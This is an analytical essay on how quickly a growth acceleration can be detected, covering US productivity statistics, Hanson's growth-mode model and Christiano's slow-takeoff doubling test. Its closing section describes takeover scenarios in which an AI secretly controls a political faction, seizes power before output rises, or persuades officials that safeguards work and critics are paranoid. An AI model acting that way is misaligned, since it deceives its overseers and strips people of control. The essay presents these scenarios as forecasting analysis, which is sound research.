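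It was still unclear after 2007 whether productivity growth had slowed. Productivity appeared to rise by more than 6% in 2009, and by June 2011 the model's probability of slow growth had fallen to about 40%. In August 2011 another data revision lowered growth over the previous three years by more than half a percentage point a year, and the probability rose to 90%. According to the figures available then, productivity had grown by 1.65% a year since 2004, compared with 3.2% a year over the previous eight years.

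A second model, described in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Matthes and Seitelman, 2020), gives a similar result for the 1970s. It tracks total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment combined. The model switches between regimes of 2% and 0.6% growth, which last about fifteen years on average. Even with data up to 2019, its probability of slow growth does not reach 90% until around 1980.

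| Change | Who or what registered it | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of 1973 | Council of Economic Advisers, in full | 1979 | 6 years |
| Slowdown of 1973 | Matthes and Seitelman's model, on later data | About 1980 | 7 years |
| Speed-up of 1996–1997 | Official and private forecasters | Early 2000 | 3 to 4 years |
| Speed-up of 1996–1997 | Kahn and Rich's model, on the data of the time | 1998 to 1999 | 1 to 2 years |
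| Slowdown of 2004 | Kahn and Rich's model, in use | August 2007, then August 2011 | 3 years, then 7 |

The last row deserves the most weight, because Kahn and Rich were running the model at the time and did not know the answer.

*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes how quickly expectations shifted from permanently fast growth to slow growth. It concludes that long-run productivity growth changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

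Recessions are much easier to detect. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, found rules that identified all twelve US recessions from 1947 to 2021 from first-published output figures, on average three months after they began. They searched millions of combinations and kept those that fitted the past perfectly, so the rules may do worse in future. But output falls in a recession, and they had twelve to learn from, whereas the postwar United States offers only one clear rise in trend productivity growth.

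### Whether there was a normal rate to depart from

All these delays are measured on the assumption that productivity normally grows by a steady percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that total factor productivity instead rises by a steady amount. With its 1947 level set to 1, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% once productivity had doubled. On this view, the slowdown of the 1970s needs no special cause, because the percentage was bound to fall.

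When fitted to US data from 1947 to 1983, a curve that grows by a steady percentage each year predicted far too much growth for the years up to 2019, while one that grows by a steady amount came close. Ten-year forecasts for 23 countries gave a similar result in most cases.

The two curves are hard to tell apart over short periods. Starting from a level of 1, steady percentage growth at rate *g* gives about 1 + *gt* + (*gt*)²/2 after *t* years, and steady additions give 1 + *gt*. The gap is (*gt*)²/2. For the gap to reach *n* times the noise σ, an observer has to wait

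*t* = √(2*n*σ) / *g*

With growth of 2%, noise of 1% and a gap of twice the noise, the observer needs ten years just to learn what kind of growth is normal.

What counts as an acceleration depends on whether productivity is expected to grow by a steady amount or a steady percentage each year. If it grows by a steady amount, its percentage growth should slowly fall, so growth that holds at 2% for decades is already an acceleration. A steady amount does not account for the burst of 1996–2004, which would have to be a temporary departure from the trend. The argument for steady amounts is about total factor productivity. Output per hour can still curve upwards, because workers have more equipment each year.

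### National accelerations that ended

The United States provides too few cases to show how often faster growth lasts. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik looked for more in *Growth Accelerations* (2005), which covers about 110 countries since the 1950s. They counted an acceleration when income per head met three conditions:

- It grew by at least 3.5% a year over the new period of about eight years.
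- That rate was at least two points higher than in the period before.
- Income ended above its earlier peak, which rules out recoveries from a slump.

They found more than 80 episodes. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade, but the timing was very hard to predict. Changes of political regime and economic reforms raised the odds, but most accelerations happened without a preceding reform, and most reforms did not produce an acceleration. In roughly half of the episodes, growth stayed at 2% or more over the following decade. Accelerations that began with outside luck, such as better export prices, tended to fade.

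An observer could not have used this definition to give early warning, since it requires seven or eight years of data after the start.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. Very fast growth, above 6% a year per head, typically lasted about nine years and then fell back towards the world average of around 2%, with China the great exception. An observer who waited seven years to be sure of such a spell would typically have had two years of it left.

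This evidence applies best to countries that are catching up. They can grow fast by copying methods used elsewhere, and they slow down as they run out of methods to copy. A worldwide acceleration would need a different source, so national booms don't directly show how long it would last. They do show how often someone watching individual countries would see growth that looks lasting but isn't. Jones and colleagues also found no sustained upward curve in total factor productivity in Korea, Taiwan or China, even during the "miracle" years.

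### How often an alarm is right

Because lasting accelerations are rare, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a lasting acceleration has a 1% chance of starting in any year, and the detector sounds in 80% of years when one starts and 5% of years when none does.

Over 1,000 years, there would be about 10 true accelerations, and the detector would catch 8. It would also sound in about 50 of the other 990 years. Only 8 of the 58 alarms would be correct, or about 14%. As a formula:

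chance that an alarm is right = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

The 1% is a reasonable assumption for the United States, which has had one clear rise in trend productivity growth in more than seventy-five years of quarterly data. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of an acceleration | Chance of catching it | Yearly false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
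|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more trustworthy, as does watching when an acceleration is more likely, but catching every acceleration barely helps. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same alarm. Someone who thinks AI has raised the yearly chance of an acceleration to 5% should consider the alarm nearly as likely to be true as false, while someone who relies on the historical rate should still think it is probably false.

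An alarm that is right 14% of the time is still useful, because the probability of an acceleration was only 1% before the alarm. The increase may justify a cheap response, such as collecting better data, though not an expensive one.

A second alarm would raise the probability to about 72% if it were independent of the first. An alarm from next year's productivity figure would not be independent, because the same boom may have caused both. Kahn and Rich's alarm, which looked false but was not, also shows that a reassuring second reading can mislead. Evidence from a separate source, such as pay or the experience of industries that adopted a technology early, is more useful.

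### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Recent US productivity growth has looked strong enough to raise this question again. A March 2026 summary from CME Group puts it at 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, though a later revision lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%. The latest quarterly figures came out on 5 November 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at a yearly rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as output rose by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. Over the previous four quarters, productivity grew by 2.1%.

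A quarterly rate says little by itself, partly because revisions are large.

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | Not yet revised |

The revisions have both raised and lowered estimates of productivity growth. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figures, lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised estimated productivity. These revisions and the new figure for the fourth quarter together raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026)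 reports that weaker investment and consumer spending reduced estimated growth in national output from 2.0% to 1.6%, and productivity growth fell with it.

Some analysts already see a lasting change. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, describes two years of output growing faster than hours as an "emerging structural shift". It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, alongside greater efficiency and a better allocation of workers. In January, economists cited by ColoradoBiz said that investment in AI was raising output while hiring slowed. This does not imply that AI makes its users more productive, because spending on chips and data centres adds to output even if the companies that rent them gain nothing.

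In August 2026 Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) was more cautious, judging that productivity gains were respectable but had "lost a bit of vigor". The second quarter's figure was later raised from 1.4% to 2.1%, which weakens the main evidence for that judgement.

AI probably did not start the acceleration, though it could have kept the faster growth going. Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth since then at 2.7% a year (*U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*). ChatGPT had come out only at the end of November 2022, and few companies can have reorganised their work around it within weeks.

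Kahn and Rich's slow and fast regimes, with productivity growth of 1.3% and 2.9% a year, give a rough way to weigh the figures. Productivity grew 2.1% over the latest four quarters, exactly midway between the two. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.1% in 2023, 2024 and 2025 is less than twice as likely under the fast regime as under the slow one. Using Batten's 2.7% raises the ratio to about three, but only because Batten starts counting where the fast growth starts.

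Matthes and Seitelman's model gave a 25% probability of fast growth at the end of 2019, and ratios of that size would raise it to between 37% and 52%. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two different measures of productivity. It suggests that the figures are compatible with a speed-up but don't establish one.

More years of the same data would settle the matter slowly. A CUSUM test with that much noise would take about 42 years to confirm a rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, and about 14 years to confirm a rise to 2.7%. Other evidence could decide it sooner:

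- **A recession.** The speed-up of the 1990s won general acceptance when productivity kept growing through the downturn of 2001. If growth since 2023 comes mainly from companies getting more out of their staff in good times, it should weaken in the next recession.
- **The spread across industries.** In the argument over the 1990s, Kevin Stiroh found that the gains had spread to industries that invested heavily in information technology, which counted against Gordon's view that they were mostly cyclical or confined to computer making. The same comparison would show whether heavy users of AI have sped up more than other industries.
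- **Pay and consumer spending.** Kahn and Rich's method depends on these growing in step with productivity. So far pay has not. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the past four quarters, less than half as much as productivity, and workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The weakness of pay could mean that the productivity gains are temporary. But pay would also lag in a true acceleration if AI raised output and most of the gains went to the owners of the machines. A model in which pay follows productivity would be slow to detect such an acceleration, so its users would need to watch pay and profits separately.

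Even a confirmed speed-up might be modest. Growth of 2.9% would only match US growth from 1948 to 1973 and again around 2000, and would be far below the growth Hanson has in mind. The same test would confirm a larger change much sooner, taking a little under two years if productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 5%.

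## Turning past transitions into years of warning

A statistical test confirms a large acceleration sooner than a small one, but a large acceleration may also leave less time between its first signs and its full effect. To estimate the warning time, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly the next transition would unfold. The forecaster can estimate that speed from Hanson's model of growth modes, which describes how growth moves from one rate to the next.

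### The speed and date of the next mode

Hanson assumes that the next transition will multiply the growth rate by about as much as earlier ones did. He includes the growth of animal brains before humans, when the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years. In the preferred version of his model, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 from brain growth to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming and 140 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks after the next transition.

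Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the version of his model. The version with four added terms fits the past almost as well and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by 19% a year, which is very fast but would give people far more time. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

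Hanson dated the transition by counting how many times output doubled in each mode. It doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. By one way of counting, industry had already passed both numbers, so the predicted dates were 1976 and 1996. In the preferred version, industry becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, and starting the count then gives 2067 and 2075. The sixteen doublings of brain size give 2072 or 2120. One version of the model thus produces dates up to 144 years apart.

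In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson predicted that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy doubling every fifteen years would soon double in a week to a month. He wrote on his blog that the published opening, which has him expecting such a change, was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that it "may" come. When a reader at Econlib (2008) asked what a monthly doubling could mean, the economist Arnold Kling answered that the world would produce twice as much real stuff every month.

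The article's arithmetic also has a problem. Fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. A week to a month is right only for an economy that already doubles every 6.3 years, which the world economy has never done. The difference matters because, in Hanson's model, a slower new mode also takes longer to arrive.

### How one mode takes over from another

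Suppose the old mode's output *x* grows at a steady rate *g* and the new mode's output *y* at a steady rate *h*. Hanson's formula, given earlier, is

total = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Raising a quantity to the power *a* multiplies its growth rate by *a*, so *x*^*a* grows at *ag* and *y*^*a* grows at *ah*. Their sum grows at the average of these two rates, weighted by the size of each part. Taking the power 1/*a* then divides the growth rate by *a*, which leaves

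growth of total = (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *h*

Here *w* is the new mode's weight, *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list exchange, a reader doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years when the economy doubled every fifteen. Hanson replied that growth in the middle of a transition is only half as fast as it will be at the end. At that midpoint, *w* is one half and *g* is close to zero.

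The odds of the new mode's weight to the old mode's are *w* / (1 − *w*), which equals (*y*/*x*)^*a*. Because *y*/*x* grows at the rate *h* − *g*, the odds grow exponentially at *a* × (*h* − *g*). The time from one stage of the transition to another is therefore

time = ln(later odds / earlier odds) / (*a* × (*h* − *g*))

Hanson's fitted values of *a* are 0.094 for industry and 2.4 for farming. At the same growth rates, a transition like the one to farming would therefore be about 25 times as quick as one like the transition to industry.

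### From half a point to doubling every year

If an economy doubles every fifteen years and a new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, *g* is 4.6% a year and *h* is about 1,570%. The formula uses continuously compounded rates, so doubling every year corresponds to a rate of 69%.

The new mode adds half a percentage point to growth when its weight is 0.03%, or odds of about 1 to 3,100. The whole economy doubles every year when that weight reaches about 4%, or odds of 1 to 23. Between these two points the odds rise 135-fold, and the natural logarithm of 135 is 4.9. With *a* at 0.094, the odds grow at a rate of 147% a year, so the rise takes 4.9/1.47, or about 3.3 years. With *a* at 2.4, it takes about seven weeks.

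The table shows what yearly statistics would record in the gradual case, counting from the moment when the new mode adds half a point.

| Year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|
| Year before | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 154% |
| 5 | Output becomes 25 times as large |

Without the new mode, growth would be 4.7% every year. With it, growth in the first year looks like that of a good year in an ordinary boom, but growth in the fourth year has no precedent.

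Hanson's 2008 article gives a similar timetable. He wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would double annually within three years of a "noticeable departure from typical fluctuations", and might grow a million-fold within two more years. The formula also gives three years for the first stage, but it gives only about 400-fold growth in the next two years, and million-fold growth in nearly three.

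Three years before annual doubling, the new mode adds only about 0.8 percentage points to growth. That may not be "noticeable", because world growth can easily vary by that much from one year to the next.

Hanson's 2000 paper uses an even lower threshold for noticing a transition. In its example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6% above its previous rate. For an economy growing at 4.7%, that is less than 0.3 percentage points. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BCE to 2040. The formula gives about seven years between these two points, one more than Hanson does. Hanson's example also starts more abruptly, since the effect in 2041 is more than 15 times the effect in 2040, whereas under the formula it grows about 4.4-fold a year.

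Because the effect grows so quickly, better statistics would add little warning time. An observer who could detect a departure half as large would notice it less than six months earlier.

### How much time is left after detection

Hanson's 2008 article also describes past transitions as "seemingly unheralded", and Roodman writes that people hardly foresaw them. This is compatible with Hanson's later claim that people can track an acceleration as it happens, but it means that all of the warning has to come after growth has begun to rise.

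Suppose world growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and statisticians publish each annual figure three months after the year ends. Observers use the same CUSUM threshold as in the earlier examples, 4.6, and know in advance what path an acceleration would take. If the economy were heading toward a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, growth of 5.9% in the first year would not convince them, but 10% in the second year would. They would see the second figure two and a quarter years after the acceleration began. If the point of no return comes when the economy starts to double annually, they would have about thirteen months left.

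An observer who waited for one more annual figure as confirmation would get it about a month before annual doubling began. Quarterly figures would help only a little, because they are noisier. Official forecasters took three to four years to accept the US speed-up of the 1990s, and a delay that long would use up all the time available. Forecasters would presumably react faster to growth of 10%, because it is too large to mistake for a small change in trend.

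The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times that appear in Hanson's work or follow from his figures. The last column assumes a transition as sharp as the one to farming.

| New doubling time | Time to annual doubling, if gradual | Time to confirm faster growth | Time left | Time to annual doubling, if sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 weeks | 1.9 years | 2.25 years | None | 4 weeks |
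| 2.3 weeks | 3.3 years | 2.25 years | 1.1 years | 7 weeks |
| 1 month | 6.4 years | 4.25 years | 2.1 years | 3 months |
| 2 months | 13 years | 6.25 years | 6.8 years | 6 months |
| 3 months | 20 years | 8.25 years | 11.8 years | 9 months |

A gradual transition takes roughly 75 doubling times at the new growth rate, and a sharp one takes about three. Every sharp transition would be over before the first annual figure came out, leaving no time for warning.

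Hanson's estimates of the transition's length have varied, and the longer warning in his later estimate may come largely from a forecast of slower growth afterwards. His 2000 paper considered doubling times measured in weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change to take less than five years and to end with the economy doubling every month or faster. In the 2023 text quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the economy doubles every few months or faster after a transition of roughly a decade.

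### What the method would have predicted in the past

Hanson's check using only data up to 1900 also forecast twentieth-century growth. The version with four terms predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it misdated the crossover to industry by forty years. That implied average growth of 3.1% a year instead of 3.7%, a smaller error than the totals suggest.

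The 37-fold rise is partly an assumption. Hanson took his modern figures from De Long, who thought that ordinary statistics miss most improvements in the quality and variety of goods. According to Roodman, De Long therefore added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. If he spread it evenly, it doubles the twentieth-century rise, which would otherwise be about 18-fold. It also adds about 0.7 percentage points to the annual industrial growth rate, which makes the next mode look faster too.

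A forecaster in 1900 also had an easy task, because the acceleration was already in the data. Anyone using the method before the next transition is in the position of someone in 1700 who had seen only the earlier transitions. We can use Hanson's fitted values to work out what his method would have predicted in 1700.

| Forecast made in 1700 | Prediction | Hanson's fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the next mode | 4 to 6 years | 6.3 years |
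| Date when it becomes the larger part | About 3200 | 2020 |
| Time for its weight to rise from a tenth to nine tenths | About 17 years | About 430 years |

The date is based on the assumption that farming lasts for as many doublings as hunting did. The length is based on the assumption that the forecaster guesses the new growth rate correctly and expects the transition to be as sharp as the one to farming, the only example then available.

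The method predicts the new growth rate well, although the world economy has actually grown more slowly than the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years implies. It misses the date of the transition by over a thousand years and makes the transition 25 times too fast. The error in transition speed matters most here because warning time depends directly on how long the transition takes. In 1700, that error would have led people to expect less warning than they got. Someone who expects the next transition to be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution could make the opposite error and get less warning than they expect.

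### Two transitions, one of them in dispute

A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* argues that anyone who predicts a fourth value from three should allow for massive errors, unless the model leaves very little room for variation. Predictions of the transition's shape are even less reliable, because Hanson has only two values of *a*.

Suppose the next value comes from the same source as those two, with no trend from one transition to the next. The new value is then equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three. If the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks, there is a one in three chance that the economy takes more than 3.3 years to go from half a point of extra growth to annual doubling, and a one in three chance that it takes less than seven weeks.

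Even the value for farming is uncertain. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposes that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did from 1600 to 1900. This conflicts with his earlier fit, in which farming arrived abruptly. He cites archaeological finds, including stone spear points much older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of later sites. These finds suggest that new ways of living developed gradually, but they don't show how fast the population grew.

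Hanson wrote in a 2008 article that each transition took much less time than output had previously taken to double. In his fitted model, the industrial transition took about 47% of the old doubling time and the farming transition about 1%. Output now doubles in fifteen years, so the next transition would take about seven years at the industrial share or eight weeks at the farming share. If farming instead took 95,000 years to arrive, its share was about 42%, and both shares would give six or seven years. Hanson's hope of several years' warning therefore depends partly on how population changed in prehistory, and the figures for that are little better than guesses.

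The choice of curve matters as much. The four-term version adds the modes together, which makes *a* equal to one. A mode that doubled every 2.3 weeks would then take about sixteen weeks to get from half a point to annual doubling. If growth is instead hyperbolic, with Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *B*, the same change takes about 33 years. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

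### The accelerations left out

Hanson's sample contains only accelerations that succeeded. We can use it to estimate how growth would rise during a transition, but not how often a similar rise leads to one. Growth also rose in Song China, the Dutch Republic and England after 1663, and in each case most of the increase did not last. Someone who saw growth of 5.9% would have to consider how many ordinary booms begin that way.

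The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings make the same point about early-warning signals. Researchers who look only at systems that changed suddenly will find patterns that came before the change, but the same patterns may be just as common in systems where no such change happened. To judge a signal, researchers also need cases where it appeared and no change followed.

Roodman raises a deeper version of this problem. When he starts his model a million years ago, the takeoff of human growth is very unlikely, yet it happened. One explanation he considers is that only a species whose growth had taken off could write a paper about it. If so, economists would find successful accelerations in their past however rare these are, and their own history would be a poor guide to how often accelerations succeed.

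### Responses that take as long as before

If the next transition resembles past ones, the warning shortens in proportion to the new doubling time. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same *a*, the 430 years of the industrial transition shrink to three. Both transitions last about 68 doublings of the new mode, so they are equally gradual when measured in doublings. But legislatures would not work any faster, so one that needs two years to pass a law would use up two of the three years.

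People can now detect changes in growth sooner than they could in 1800. But institutions would have to respond about 140 times as fast to keep up, and nothing suggests they have improved nearly that much.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 text that calls a decade "plenty of time" for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's goals. That may be right about testing, which companies can repeat many times in a decade. The claim is less convincing for responses that require governments to agree, and it makes no allowance for a transition that takes three years. Hanson also thought another transition, to even faster growth, might follow within a year or two.

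In his 2008 article, Hanson expected an economy of fast machine minds to shorten the time organisations take to reach decisions, and to push aside slow human committees and regulators. Faster decisions might allow a faster response, but the people meant to use the warning would by then have lost much of their influence, possibly well before the economy began to double every year.

### Whether a weak base rate is better than none

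When critics called his use of history arbitrary, Hanson replied in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that they had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change. In 2008 he had written that it would be foolish both to expect every pattern to continue and to ignore the patterns we see. Roodman defends the use of long-run history on similar grounds, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts become more accurate when people combine the details of a case with the record of similar cases.

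*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past transitions are comparable cases. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth, people would work out the effects of the explosion, and nobody would object that past economic changes took much longer. The paper concludes that a forecaster has to understand how an event works before deciding which past events to compare it with.

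This is a good reason not to treat the record as a limit on how fast AI could change the world, but it doesn't provide another estimate of how long the change would take. When Hanson pressed the point, the critic argued that a fairly simple computer program could plan almost anything effectively, and asked why finding one should take long. If he is right, progress could be quick, but his argument gives no reason to expect a month rather than ten years.

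Hanson's base rate is therefore still a useful starting point, provided the forecaster keeps its full range. If the economy ends up doubling every two months, a government that needs five years to respond could have enough time, but only if the transition is about as gradual as the industrial one. Based on two past cases, the chance of such a gradual transition is roughly one in three.

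## Whether output would speed up before it is too late to act

Every estimate of warning time so far assumes that growth starts to rise before it is too late to act, which may be false for AI. An AI system could become impossible to control while the economy still grows at its usual rate, and then even perfect growth statistics would give no warning. Paul Christiano thinks growth would probably rise well before that point, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it probably would not.

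### Christiano's doubling test

In a 2018 essay, Christiano turned his view into a test. He expected world output to double over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and likewise over an eight-year interval before the first two-year doubling. People who work on AI risk use "takeoff" for AI's move from minor to overwhelming influence, and they call a takeoff slow if it passes this test.

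It would be slow only by comparison, since output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about five times the world average for 2000–2019. If Christiano is right, people would have a few years in which AI was plainly transforming the world. They could test safety methods on real systems, and governments could learn what they were dealing with. He warned that so much would be happening that people could easily waste those years unless they had prepared.

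He argues that somebody will build a somewhat worse version of a machine before the best version, because it is easier to build. Since a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect, he expects growth to rise before the most powerful version exists. He adds that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train one that would transform the world without being able to take it over. He thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

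The first step is hard to dispute. The second holds only if a slightly worse AI is just slightly less useful and arrives years rather than weeks before the better one.

### Whether past growth passes the test

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author, took world output estimates from Wikipedia, most of them from De Long's series. For each date, he found the number of years, *n*, that output had taken to double, then checked for an earlier doubling that took 4*n* years or less and finished before the later one began.

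| Doubling | Length | Earlier doubling required within | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BCE | 6,000 years | 24,000 years | Probably fails |
| 4000 to 3000 BCE | 1,000 years | 4,000 years | Fails |
| After 1300 | 300 years | 1,200 years | Passes, on a technicality |
| All others, including the Industrial Revolution | | | Pass |

The case after 1300 is odd because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. Output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200, which is enough to pass the test, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1300.

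Both failures come from the period with the worst data. For the older one, AI Impacts had so few figures that it had to extrapolate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so at that pace the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. This is well over the limit of 24,000 years, but a modest error in the data could change the result. Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE is 3.34 million people, and a common figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million. If the population in 25,000 BCE was really 2 million, it doubled in 15,000 years and the case passes.

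The second failure depends on how far apart in time the estimates in the series are. Christiano has quoted population figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE, 14 million for 3000 BCE and 50 million for 1000 BCE. These imply a doubling time of about 3,900 years before 3000 BCE and 1,100 years after it. The ratio is about 3.6, so on these figures growth just passes the test. But there is no figure between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, so the data would smooth over any jump in that period.

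Christiano had said that his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed out the AI Impacts result, he agreed that this was wrong and said that a failure would probably resemble the farming transition sped up 10,000 times. He also suspected that better data would make the early jumps look less abrupt. In the same exchange, he estimated a roughly 30% chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling.

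History therefore offers one great transition that passed the test and one that may have failed it, which is little to base a forecast on. The models fitted to that history also disagree. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano sees AI as a further, faster step in hyperbolic growth that is already under way. Hyperbolic growth passes the test easily. On Roodman's curve without shocks, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling would end about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began. Growth that follows Hanson's modes can fail the test, even in a transition he counts as gradual. In his three-year transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks, output would rise by only about 47% in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

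### An economy of people and AI

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on output until the last moment. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Like any small, fast-growing sector, the AI part would barely change total output until it was about to overtake the rest.

Christiano's reply works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people:

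output = human output + AI output

This is Hanson's formula with *a* equal to one. Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output *A* grow *k*-fold every year. Total output doubles over the next year if

1 + *kA* = 2 × (1 + *A*), or *A* = 1 / (*k* − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Total output is then twice human output, and a year later it is four times. Four years before the doubling begins, AI output is 1/81 of human output, so total output roughly doubles over those four years. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. Total output is then only about 12% higher than it was four years earlier.

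The table shows the growth that yearly statistics would record in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The last row uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of warning time.

| | AI output triples yearly | Grows fourfold | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Third year before | 7.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Second year before | 20% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
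| Last year before | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| Rise over all four years | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| Observers can confirm the rise | 21 months before | 9 months before | 3 months after |

With tenfold growth, the one-year doubling has already begun when the first convincing figure arrives. The fourfold case fails Christiano's test but still gives some warning. The tripling case shows that even an economy that passes the test may give less than two years' warning, because the four-year doubling can end just as the one-year doubling begins. People would have to act during the early part of the rise, before they knew whether the economy would pass the test.

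Human output would normally grow too. If it grows by 3% a year, total output in the tripling case rises about 2.2-fold over the four years, and the dividing line becomes AI-sector growth of about 3.2-fold a year.

Christiano thought the economic output of general AI was already growing more than threefold a year. He raised his probability of the faster case from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he now placed nearly all the probability on paths close to the dividing line. He put less than 10% on truly abrupt jumps.

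He did not go higher because he expects several things to slow the AI sector or spread its effects over more years. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, will not double progress. Investment has driven part of recent growth, and companies that already spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars can't keep multiplying their spending. People and AI systems also produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone.

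Hanson's formula gives a rough idea of how much complementarity matters. If AI output grows tenfold a year, total output rises by 12% before its first one-year doubling when *a* is 1 (simple addition), and by 52% when *a* is 0.5. Fivefold growth in AI output would fail the test when *a* is 1 but passes comfortably when *a* is 0.5. A commenter who expects a fast takeoff thinks complementarity will be too low to matter, but says they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

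Other considerations made Christiano expect a faster change. AI research employs few people, while a large share of AI systems might work on it. If companies used half of their AI labour to improve AI, progress could speed up noticeably once that labour matched millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the economy. AI output would then grow faster each year, and the table, which assumes constant growth rates, would overstate the length of the warning.

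### Whether the point of no return comes first

Kokotajlo rejects output as a measure of how close the danger from AI is. He thinks people could reach a point of no return, where they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk, years before anything visibly goes wrong. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow once those capabilities exist. He thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

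An AI might be able to seize power before AI speeds up output. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would not noticeably raise output, but it might be clever enough to secretly control a political faction. Companies also need years to design products and build factories, while conquest can be faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

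Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might not have to seize power, and might only need to persuade the people in charge that existing safeguards work and that the critics are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. Rival governments could also keep their best AI secret for military reasons. Little of it would then be on sale, so output would reflect little of the change.

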